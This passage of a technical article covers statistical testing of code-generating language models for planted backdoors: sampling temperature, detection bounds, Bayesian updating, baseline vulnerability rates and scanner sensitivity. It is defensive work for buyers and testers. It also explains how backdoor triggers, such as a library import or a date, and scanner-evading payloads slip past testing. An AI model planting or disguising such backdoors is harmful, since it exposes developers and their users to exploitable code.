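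In the profile page example, suppose the trigger is present and, where the two completions diverge, the model gives 60% probability to the safe one and 40% to the payload. At temperature 1.0, the payload appears in 40% of completions. At 0.2, a low setting that shifts probability toward the likelier completion, it appears in about 12%, so more than three times as many samples are needed to see it. At zero, the software always chooses the safe completion. A thousand repeats would not reveal the payload, although a developer using the model at temperature 1.0 would soon encounter it.

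*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument formally for harmful text. If a model's single output at temperature zero is safe, the measured risk for that prompt is exactly zero, whatever the total probability of harmful outputs.

In two experiments, sampling at higher temperatures produced outputs that were less common at temperature zero. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. On requests with an earlier date, the agents still uploaded credentials at most 0.6% of the time at temperature zero and 2–4% of the time at temperature 2.0. A model trained on the same conversations without the poison never uploaded them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports the same effect for harmless code. Secure ways of calling a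 library that were rare in the training data made up 12.4% of output at temperature zero and 28.7% at 1.0.

Raising the temperature can instead lower the activation rate when the payload is the model's most likely output. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) covers small models that describe code in words. When 0.05% of the training examples were poisoned, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the activation rate for two of the triggers in one model. With 0.5% or more poisoned, activation stayed above 94% at every setting.

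A buyer doesn't know which case applies, but testing only at temperature zero is the riskier choice. If the payload has 60% probability, sampling at 1.0 instead of zero lowers its rate from 100% to 60%, so the buyer needs about 1.7 times as many completions. If the payload has 40% probability, testing at zero never produces it. So it makes sense to draw at least some of the samples at temperature 1.0, even for a model that developers will run at a lower setting.

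Reusing a seed causes a similar problem. The seed determines the random numbers used to pick tokens, so ten calls with the same context, seed and settings normally return the same completion ten times. Using a different seed for each call and recording it keeps the samples separate and the test reproducible.

A model's output can vary slightly even at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues explain that servers process many requests together, and the order in which they add numbers can change rounding errors enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds at each temperature. The verdict on whether the model had complied changed between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at 1.0. Some of the changes at zero probably came from the judge, whose verdicts also varied.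 Because the variation at zero is so small, repeated runs there are a poor substitute for sampling at higher temperatures.

Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective n in a different way. Suppose a security team writes ten web handlers and asks a language model for a hundred variations on each, changing variable names and wording. The team has 1,000 prompts, but if none of the ten originals imports `ledgerkit`, none of the variations will either. This makes m close to 10 for finding the trigger. The same applies to a thousand files from ten repositories if the trigger is a house style or licence header that a whole repository shares. If one repository in a hundred has such a trigger, a sample of ten has at most a 9.6% chance of including one that does.

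*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can change whether the resulting code is secure. The effect appeared at temperature zero and at 0.8, where the experimenters drew ten completions for each version of the prompt to separate the effect from sampling noise. Variations of a triggered context therefore still give the payload more chances to appear, much as repeats do. A buyer should count these variations as repeats when calculating the chance of detection, unless a variation could itself introduce a trigger.

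### Giving repeats to the prompts most likely to fail

A buyer who has collected contexts can choose which ones to sample more. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They drew five responses per prompt from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and separately drew 150 per prompt to find out which prompts could produce a failure.

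The share of unsafe responses was almost identical in the two runs, at 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. But the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. A prompt with a 1% chance of failing on each draw has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five draws and a 78% chance in 150.

They then trained a classifier on the five-draw results and the text of the prompts, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. For Qwen, sorting prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as chance, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

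The ranking works because failures cluster among similar prompts, and it needs some failures to learn from. A precise backdoor may cause none in the first round, so any failures the buyer sees there would be the model's ordinary mistakes, and the ranking would lead to more of those. The method should help more against a leaky backdoor, such as the one Schuster and colleagues planted through the training corpus, which often made the model suggest insecure encryption in untargeted files too. A few early failures of that kind would direct sampling towards encryption code, where the trigger is also more likely to have an effect. None of these studies tested the ranking on a planted backdoor.

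Choosing how often to repeat each prompt after seeing results also complicates the statistics. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many responses to a prompt it takes to get the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent, that number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p, where p is the prompt's failure rate. The method gives each prompt its own sampling budget but fixes the budgets before sampling starts, because adjusting them in response to outputs would invalidate the guarantee. A buyer could search adaptively for payloads and keep a separate, fixed sample for calculating what a clean result means.

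Buyers who hold the weights can measure rare failures with fewer samples. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking them through timing. Two thousand completions typically showed no insecure comparison, and directly measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand. Their method compares the next-token probabilities of the two versions and exaggerates the difference until the failure becomes common. It then measures the exaggerated failure rate and uses it to calculate the original one.

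With up to about 1,000 labelled completions, the method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But the tester has to name the failure in advance and supply the prompts on which to measure it. The method can make a rare payload easier to see, but only if the tester has a context that contains the trigger.

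## What does a clean result prove?

A buyer whose test found no planted vulnerability knows n, the number of completions examined, but not p, the chance that one completion exposes the backdoor. The detection formula gives the chance of a clean result for any assumed p, so the buyer can use it to find how high p could be before a clean result would have been unlikely.

### The highest rate that fits a clean test

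For n independent completions, setting that chance, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For more than about 30 samples, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 medical article, using an example that Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have given a new contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction, while the old agent causes serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting operations with no complications.

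A buyer with 3,000 clean completions gets an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of vulnerable completions. The 500 developers from the earlier example together receive 20,000 suggestions a day, or 10 million in about two working years. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 of those would be vulnerable. A model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing the test.

The 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability, because that also depends on what the buyer believed before the test.

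The bound also covers only payloads that the scanner can detect. Since p is q × a × s, the buyer has to divide by s to get a limit on all payloads. With a scanner that catches 80%, the limit rises from 10,000 to 12,500. If the attacker disguises the payload so that the scanner catches only one in ten, the limit is 100,000. If the scanner never catches it, the test sets no limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs the model receives in use. All the failures could occur on inputs that the test almost never samples but users send constantly. For example, a model could produce 3,000 clean completions on public code and still insert a payload in 90% of the profile pages that import `ledgerkit`. Kaur also compared two public test sets of harmful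 requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries were ordinary chat, so the gap between test prompts and real attack traffic could be smaller.

When a whole repository shares a trigger, n is the number of repositories. If the 3,000 files come from 60 repositories, the clean result only puts an upper bound of about 5% on the share of repositories affected.

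### How harm in use relates to detection in the test

Suppose now that the buyer does everything right and draws the test contexts at random from the contexts of use. Let L be the number of payloads that the backdoor can be expected to produce in N suggestions. One completion then contains a payload with probability L/N, and the scanner catches it with probability s. The chance that the whole test misses the backdoor is (1 − sL/N)^n, which for small rates is about

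**exp(−L · s · n/N)**

Trigger prevalence and activation rate no longer appear separately because they affect the test only through L. A trigger that is ten times as common but a tenth as likely to activate the backdoor does the same harm and is equally easy to find.

The table takes N as 10 million, with a perfect scanner (s = 1).

| Payloads in use (L) | Chance that 10,000 completions miss the backdoor | Completions for 95% detection |
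|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 3 million |
| 100 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 3,000 |

For a backdoor that will produce 100 payloads, the buyer would need 300,000 completions. These would cost about $114,000 at the earlier estimate of 38 cents each, including review. If L is 3, the required test is as large as the whole deployment, and if L is less than 3, the test must be larger than the deployment.

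This arithmetic favours an attacker who needs only a few hits. Suppose one payload in ten gets past the developer and code review into a live product. A backdoor that produces 30 payloads then gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one exploitable hole, but has a 3% chance of showing up in a test of 10,000 completions. An attacker who wants to break into thousands of unrelated websites has to accept a much higher risk of discovery than one who wants a way into a single payments system.

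### Scanning every suggestion in use

Random testing is weak here because n is a small fraction of N. The buyer can avoid this problem by scanning every suggestion the developers receive. The backdoor then stays hidden only if the scanner misses all L payloads. If the scanner catches each payload independently with probability s, the chance of that is (1 − s)^L. With s = 0.8, this is 0.8% for three payloads and effectively zero for 100. Even with s = 0.3, the chance of missing ten payloads in a row is about 3%.

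Scanning the model's code in use also removes the need to choose test contexts, because the scanner checks code written in real ones. If a trigger depends on next year's date, the scanner will be running when that date arrives. A payload it flags in time never reaches the product, even if nobody realises it was planted.

The language-model judge from the earlier estimates costs about 1.4 cents per completion, so scanning 10 million suggestions would cost about $140,000. The time people spend reviewing its flags would cost far more. If the judge flags 2% of suggestions, each developer gets a flag on four days out of five. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours over the two years. Most of that time would go to ordinary security mistakes, which are worth fixing anyway.

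Even when at least one payload is almost certain to be caught, others can get through. With 100 payloads and s = 0.8, 20 get through on average. If the buyer recognised the first catch as planted and stopped using the model, an average of only 0.25 payloads would have got through by then. But that catch would be one of some 200,000 flags, nearly all of them for unintentional errors.

The formula also fails if the misses are not independent. A scanner that misses one disguised version of completion B will probably miss the next hundred too, in which case s is close to zero for that payload and scanning more output doesn't help. A second scanner of a different kind would help more than running the first one more often.

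*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar division between testing and monitoring for AI systems in general. A regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, and a sampling test then certifies the system for that range. A monitor watches the system in use and responds when inputs fall outside that range. The certificate treats failures as random accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks, so a buyer worried about a backdoor has even more reason to keep the monitor.

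### How far a clean result should move the buyer's beliefs

Bayes' rule lets the buyer combine the test result with what they knew beforehand, which the upper bound leaves out. The buyer starts with the odds that the model has a backdoor and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result from a model with a backdoor divided by the chance of a clean result from a model without one. If reviewers correctly dismiss ordinary mistakes, a model without a backdoor always gives a clean result, so the ratio is (1 − p)^n.

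Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and then gets 10,000 clean completions. The conclusion depends on which backdoor the buyer had in mind:

- The backdoor from the earlier example, with p = 0.00072, would almost certainly have shown itself. The probability falls from 1% to about 1 in 130,000.
- A backdoor that would produce 100 payloads in 10 million suggestions had a 90% chance of passing. The probability falls only to 0.91%.
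- A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the test contexts was certain to pass, so the probability stays at 1%.

A buyer rarely knows which of the three kinds of backdoor to worry about. If all three seem equally likely, the clean result lowers the overall probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.64%. Ten times as many completions would lower it to 0.46%, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.34%. Extra samples mostly rule out backdoors that the test has already made improbable, leaving the kind that this way of testing cannot find.

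The starting belief, or prior, therefore matters a great deal, and statisticians have no neutral way to choose it. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard priors meant to represent knowing nothing about the contrast agent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limits on the reaction rate ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. When they used what doctors knew about the old agent, the limit was 0.11%. They recommend stating real prior knowledge openly instead of picking a prior because it looks cautious.

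They also describe a case in which a conservative estimate made a danger look smaller. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three, tested positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. Using the rule-of-three limit, 3/13,000, as the false-alarm rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave about 5%. A buyer should likewise treat the 10,000 vulnerable suggestions above as a limit, not a forecast.

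### Where a feasible test stops being informative

Kaur uses the same likelihood ratio to examine what a test of practical size can establish. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model, that it has an elevated harm rate or that it has an acceptable rate half as high. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds that the model has that rate, and a clean run of 458 divides them by ten. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result and being falsely certified. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet all three standards.

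The required numbers are inversely proportional to the rate. At 0.1% they are 1,386, 4,602 and 2,995, and at 0.01% they are ten times larger. By Kaur's first theorem, some test within the budget can move the odds by a chosen factor if the harm rate is above a certain threshold. By the second, no test within the budget can do so below that threshold, however varied its prompts. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts and a goal of halving the odds, the threshold is about 14 in a million.

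A buyer looking for a backdoor has a slightly easier problem, because the alternative is a model with no planted payloads, not one with half as many. Redoing Kaur's calculation for that case halves the sample sizes. At a 1% rate, 69 clean completions halve the odds of a backdoor and 230 divide them by ten. The boundary falls to about 7 in a million, just below the rate of 10 in a million for the backdoor with 100 payloads in 10 million suggestions. Halving the odds of that backdoor would take about 69,000 clean completions.

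The stakes determine how far the odds must fall. Kaur's rule is to adopt the model once the odds that it is unsafe fall below the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of adopting an unsafe model. Suppose a backdoor would cost the buyer 10,000 times as much as a needless delay. Starting from a 1% probability that the model is unsafe, the buyer has to cut the odds about a hundredfold, which for this backdoor takes about 460,000 clean completions. If a backdoor would cost only 50 times as much, the buyer would adopt the model without any test under the same rule. Without estimates of these costs and of the starting probability, a buyer has no basis for choosing 5,000 completions over 500,000.

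The theorems limit what tests can show when they draw prompts at random, and Kaur does not extend them to all testing. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the procedure would usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. Suppose, for illustration, that one complete attempt by a skilled team draws out the bad behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence than that single failure.

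To use this result, a buyer has to know how often the procedure detects the bad behaviour when it is present, so Kaur asks for a positive control, a model known to have that behaviour. The buyer could plant a backdoor in a copy of an open-weight model, give it to testers who don't know the trigger, and count how often they find it. The resulting detection rate applies to backdoors like the planted one, and may be far too high for backdoors that an attacker designs differently.

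Both theorems also assume independent trials, and Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the method is to miscount them. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Prompts written from a shared template aren't fully independent either. By the earlier formula for correlated completions, 3,000 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as about 880 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering.

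### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers debated this question in the early 1990s, when aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the same detection formula and considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

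Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, 10,000 clean completions give an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, and 500 developers would use that many in half a day. The reasoning gives no weight to the possibility that the program is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this is unrealistic, and a model buyer can reasonably believe that there is probably no backdoor at all.

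But that belief has to come from somewhere other than the test. They consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and a test that lasts a thousand. An observer can conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they gave it almost a 50% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Most of a model buyer's confidence after a modest clean test likewise comes from trust in the vendor, so evidence about who trained the model and who could alter its weights may be more useful than another 10,000 completions.

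Code models are easier to test than flight controls in that a buyer can run thousands of copies at once, so the limits are money and the effort of judging the output. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs slowly in service but can be run quickly in tests. A system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The main source of doubt then became the method for deciding whether an output is correct. In a backdoor test, that doubt is about the scanner's sensitivity, s, and a larger n does not reduce it.

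In another respect, the buyer is worse off than someone testing aircraft software, which fails by accident. Littlewood and Strigini's calculations hold when the tests are a fair sample of operational use, but a backdoor's author can make that sample unfair by choosing a trigger that testers are unlikely to include.

Engineers in some industries responded by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate protection systems. A buyer who scans the code a model writes is similarly relying less on the model.

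### What a tester can truthfully claim

Littlewood and Strigini resist the idea that there is a fixed limit to what testing can show. They speak of pairs, a claim and the confidence that the evidence supports. "We tested the model and found no backdoor" gives neither. A tester with 3,000 clean completions could write this instead:

> We drew 3,000 contexts at random from the files our developers worked on in October, at most one per repository, and generated one completion for each at temperature 1.0. Our scanner flagged 60 completions, and reviewers judged all of them to be ordinary mistakes. In a separate trial the scanner caught 80% of the payloads we had inserted ourselves. If future contexts resemble these, and if the scanner does as well on an attacker's payloads, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 completion in 800 contains a planted vulnerability. Among 10 million suggestions,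 as many as 12,500 could still contain one. We have no evidence about triggers that are absent from these files.

The sampling details let a reader check the arithmetic. As an example of what goes wrong without them, Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, though testers had drawn five responses per prompt. Readers therefore cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

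The condition about future contexts is the most likely to fail. Developers start new projects, adopt new libraries and change their formatters, and each change can bring in a trigger that October's files did not contain. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a certificate lapses when the system or its range of inputs changes materially, and the testers have to sample again. Testers should attach the same condition to their claim. They should also name the exact version of the model, because a vendor who serves it remotely can replace it the day after the test.

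## What if an honest model also writes vulnerable code?

In the sample statement above, reviewers dismissed 60 of 3,000 completions, or 2%, as ordinary mistakes. In many tests of current models, 20% or more of completions are vulnerable. The buyer then has to find a few planted flaws among hundreds of accidental ones, and can learn almost nothing from the total about whether any were planted.

### How often models write vulnerable code by accident

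Most published baseline rates come from tests that force the model to make a security choice. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gives each model 80 functions with part of the body missing. The model can fill each gap securely or insecurely, as with the profile page. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models filled the gap insecurely 44% of the time, about as often as in the first edition. The rate was 13% for encryption and 17% for SQL injection, but 85% for cross-site scripting. Veracode's explanation is that a safe database query looks the same everywhere, while safe web output depends on where the data came from, which a single function often doesn't show.

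Tests of coding agents find even higher rates of vulnerable code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 feature requests from open-source projects where human programmers had originally written a vulnerable version. An agent builds the feature, and hidden tests check for the old flaw. The security company Endor Labs runs newer agents on these tasks, and Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 89 (57%) still had the flaw. Checkmarx, another security company, paid an outside researcher to run four other models on the same benchmark, and 65–75% of their working patches had the flaw. But Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* concedes that the rates are probably lower for everyday code, because the benchmark uses features for which the vulnerable version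 is the natural one to write.

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for secure production code and named the weaknesses to avoid, but 23% of the Python programs still had one. The test overstates the rate in everyday use because it included only scenarios that had already produced a weakness.

Rates in real projects are lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey of AI-written files on GitHub in which 12.1% of the Python files had a detectable weakness. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that developers had agreed to share. Commits written almost entirely by agents added 0.47 new Semgrep findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. If a 500-token completion is about 50 lines, the agent rate is roughly one finding in 43 completions, close to the 2% assumed in the earlier cost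 estimates.

The software around the model also affects how often it writes vulnerable code. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested 27 set-ups on 730 prompts that didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code for 288 of the prompts when used alone and for 229 when used inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The choice of detector can matter more than either. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) checked the same 250 outputs with two detectors. Semgrep flagged 6.4%, and their own company's analyser flagged 64.8%. In their main test, the analyser flagged 55.8% of 3,500 outputs but mathematically proved the flaw for only 30%.

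| Study | Tasks | Scoring | Run or paid for by | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein and colleagues | 250 Python prompts asking for secure code | Semgrep | Stanford University (run) | 23% |
| Flood | 730 prompts, 27 languages | 72 automated detectors | IOActive, a security consultancy | About a third |
| Veracode | 80 gaps in functions, four languages | Its own static analyser | Veracode | 44% |
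| Blain and Noiseux | 500 security-critical prompts | Their own analyser | Cobalt AI, their company | 56% |
| Haynes | Features in real projects | Hidden security tests | Endor Labs | 57% of working patches |
| Checkmarx | Same benchmark, four models | Hidden security tests | Checkmarx | 65–75% of working patches |

The calculations below use b = 0.19, which lies between the rates for everyday code and those for the harder tests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports this rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on prompts without any of the politically sensitive details the company was studying.

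### Why the overall rate hides a backdoor

Suppose a buyer draws contexts at random. In the share without the trigger, 1 − q, completions are vulnerable at rate b. In the share with it, q, they are vulnerable at about rate a, ignoring the few accidental flaws in completions where the payload fails to appear. The overall rate is (1 − q)b + qa, which simplifies to

**b + q(a − b)**

With b = 0.19, a = 0.9 and q at 1 in 1,000, the backdoor raises the overall rate from 19% to 19.071%.

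Suppose the buyer tries to detect that rise by comparing the suspect model with a clean one that has the same baseline, using n completions from each. By chance alone, the difference between the two measured rates varies with a standard error of √(2b(1 − b)/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

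**n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × b(1 − b) ÷ [q(a − b)]²**

The comparison takes about 4.8 million completions per model. At 5 cents per completion for generation and judging, that costs $480,000 for the two models. If the buyer can instead recognise the payload as planted, the sample size is the earlier 3/p. With a perfect scanner, a 95% chance of detection then takes about 3,300 completions, and the same 80% chance as in the comparison takes about 1,800.

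Because q is squared in the formula for comparing rates, a trigger that is ten times rarer needs a sample a hundred times larger.

| Trigger prevalence (q) | Comparing overall rates, completions per model | Recognising the payload, completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48,000 | 330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 million | 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 480 million | 33,000 |

Even a buyer who ran 4.8 million completions would have trouble interpreting the result, because two honest models rarely write insecure code at the same rate. The 11 newest models that Veracode tested ranged from 32% to 50% insecure, a spread about 250 times as large as the backdoor's effect. Running Opus inside Claude Code changed its rate by 8 percentage points. A larger sample measures such differences more precisely but doesn't show what caused them. Comparing the two models context by context removes some of this variation,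 as a later section explains.

A backdoor is hardest to detect in the classes of flaw that models already produce often. Suppose the buyer counts only cross-site scripting, in contexts that put user input on a page, and q is still 1 in 1,000. At Veracode's 85% baseline, a payload that appears in 90% of triggered completions raises the overall rate by only 0.005 percentage points, and the buyer would need about 800 million completions per model to detect it. The unpoisoned Qwen model had a rate of 1.2% on the real scripts that Tran and colleagues used. At that baseline, about 240,000 completions per model would be enough.

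A backdoor also adds few vulnerabilities compared with the many that models already write by accident. But a planted flaw is more useful to attackers than an accidental one, because they know in advance what it looks like and whose code will contain it. This lets them prepare the exploit before the code ships.

### Nine planted flaws among 1,900

At q = 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 completions contains about ten with the trigger, and about nine of those contain the payload. About 1,900 others are vulnerable by accident. Reviewing them all, at the earlier estimate of ten minutes per flagged completion, takes about 320 hours and costs $32,000.

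The earlier table's estimate of 31 review hours for a trigger this rare is based on the judge flagging only 2% of completions. That rate suits a sample of everyday work, where many contexts involve no security choice. A buyer who samples mostly web handlers and database code will see many more accidental flaws, but also more places where the payload could appear.

Ten minutes may also be too little time to review a patch. Haynes assumes half an hour for each patch written by an agent, so reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working patches would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate them.

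The 3,300 figure also assumes that reviewers can tell a planted flaw from an accidental one, but in an ordinary review they decide only whether the code is vulnerable. If reviewers correctly marked all nine payloads as vulnerable and sent them back for repair with the other 1,900, the buyer would still conclude that the model was honest but careless. If they recognised one planted flaw in ten as suspicious, the required sample would be ten times as large.

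A backdoor is easier to find when the model writes fewer accidental flaws. Asking for secure code helps little. It added 1 to 8 percentage points to the share of secure, working patches in the study that Checkmarx funded, and it cut the vulnerable share from 64.8% to 60.8% in a smaller test by Blain and Noiseux. Einstein and colleagues cut vulnerable output by up to 48%, for about $150 per model, by automatically rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request) in response to the flaws that Semgrep found. Halving the accidental flaws here would save 160 hours of review. That saving helps only if the backdoor still works under the new prompt. In tests by Tran and colleagues, triggered rates barely changed when the prompt asked for secure code, but another backdoor might stop working under different instructions and reappear when developers drop them.

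### The detector as a measuring instrument

A detector has a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f, which is the share of sound completions it flags. If a share r of completions is vulnerable, the detector flags a share sr + f(1 − r) of all completions.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of vulnerable completions (s = 0.8) and 5% of sound ones (f = 0.05). If 1,900 of 10,000 completions are vulnerable, it flags 1,520 of those and 405 sound ones. The total of 1,925 is close to the true 1,900 because the 405 false alarms roughly offset the 380 vulnerable completions it missed. A buyer who knows s and f can calculate the true share of vulnerable completions as (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f).

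These errors also reduce the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one to s − f, or 0.75, of its original size. Comparing overall rates then takes about 8.6 million completions per model instead of 4.8 million. If the buyer looks for the payload, the required sample grows only by a factor of 1/s, from 3,300 to about 4,160, but false alarms add about 68 hours of review per 10,000 completions.

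Buyers can choose among four kinds of detector, which make different mistakes:

- **Static analysers** are cheap and give repeatable results, but they find only the patterns their rules cover. Blain and Noiseux had proofs for 90 flaws, and six standard tools together caught two of them. The result may say little about web code, because the tools failed mainly on one kind of arithmetic overflow. The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic, so some of those flaws may be harmless on a 64-bit server. Veracode avoided the problem by testing only four classes that its own analyser handles accurately.
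- **Language-model judges** can recognise flaws that no rule describes. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review their own proven flaws, the models caught 70 of 89, or 79%. But all 89 samples were vulnerable, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. A judge that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.
- **Running an exploit** gives the strongest evidence that a flaw is real. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarises BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks finished web applications and breaks into about half of those that work correctly. An exploit finds only the flaw that somebody wrote it for, so a planted flaw elsewhere in the same program could pass. Such tests also make mistakes, and Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes errors in both directions that the company had to correct.
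- **Human reviewers** can notice that something is odd as well as insecure, but they are slow. Some flaws are also very small. In one task that Haynes describes, the code is safe if it copies an array's data before storing its length and exploitable if those two lines are swapped. Both versions pass every functional test in the project.

To estimate s, the buyer can seed the test with known payloads. Someone who doesn't operate the detector writes vulnerable versions of ordinary completions and mixes them into the sample, which the detector and reviewers process as usual. The share of seeds they catch is the estimate of s. To estimate f, experts carefully check a few hundred completions, and the buyer counts how many of the sound ones the detector flagged. Appen's *Security Benchmark* takes a similar approach, scoring 21 models mainly by the share they find of 141 human-verified vulnerabilities.

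A hundred seeds give only a rough estimate of the detector's sensitivity. If it catches 80 of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. Planning for 71% raises the required sample from 4,160 to about 4,700. The choice of seeds matters more than this imprecision, because a hundred copies of completion B would show only how well the detector finds completion B. The seeds should cover several vulnerability classes and several ways of writing each flaw.

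The estimate of s may still be far too high for payloads disguised to pass standard scanners, like those of Yan, Wang and colleagues. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the required sample grows eightfold, from 4,160 to about 33,300. At the 19% baseline, that sample would also contain about 6,300 accidental flaws, which would take about 1,050 hours to review if the detector flagged them all.

A detector that catches ordinary flaws much more often than it catches the payload can make the backdoored model look safer. Suppose it catches 80% of accidental flaws and 10% of payloads, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. It flags about 19% of completions without the trigger but only 11% of those with it, assuming that the payload completions contain no other flaws. The backdoor therefore slightly lowers the buyer's overall count of flagged completions.

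### Telling planted flaws from accidental ones

A model learns a planted flaw from poisoned examples, so it may repeat the same unusual structure in many unrelated files. For example, a profile page, an invoice and a search form might all bypass Flask's escaping in the same way. This repetition may reveal the flaw, and Yan, Arora and colleagues built their scanner around this kind of similarity.

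But honest models also repeat the same flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) measured how often the same web application feature comes with the same flaw behind it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a recurrence score of 51%. Flaws also carried over between unrelated kinds of application, and many survived when the experimenters reworded the request. If a buyer sorted the 1,900 accidental flaws by structure, the largest groups would probably be the model's own recurring mistakes, and nine copies of a payload would be a small group among them.

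A flaw that depends on something irrelevant to the task is a stronger clue. Whether a file imports `ledgerkit` shouldn't affect how a web handler escapes a visitor's name. The buyer can copy a flagged context, remove the import from the copy, and generate ten new completions from each version. A backdoor with a = 0.9 should produce the payload in about nine of the ten with the import and almost none of the ten without it. An accidental flaw should appear about equally often in both.

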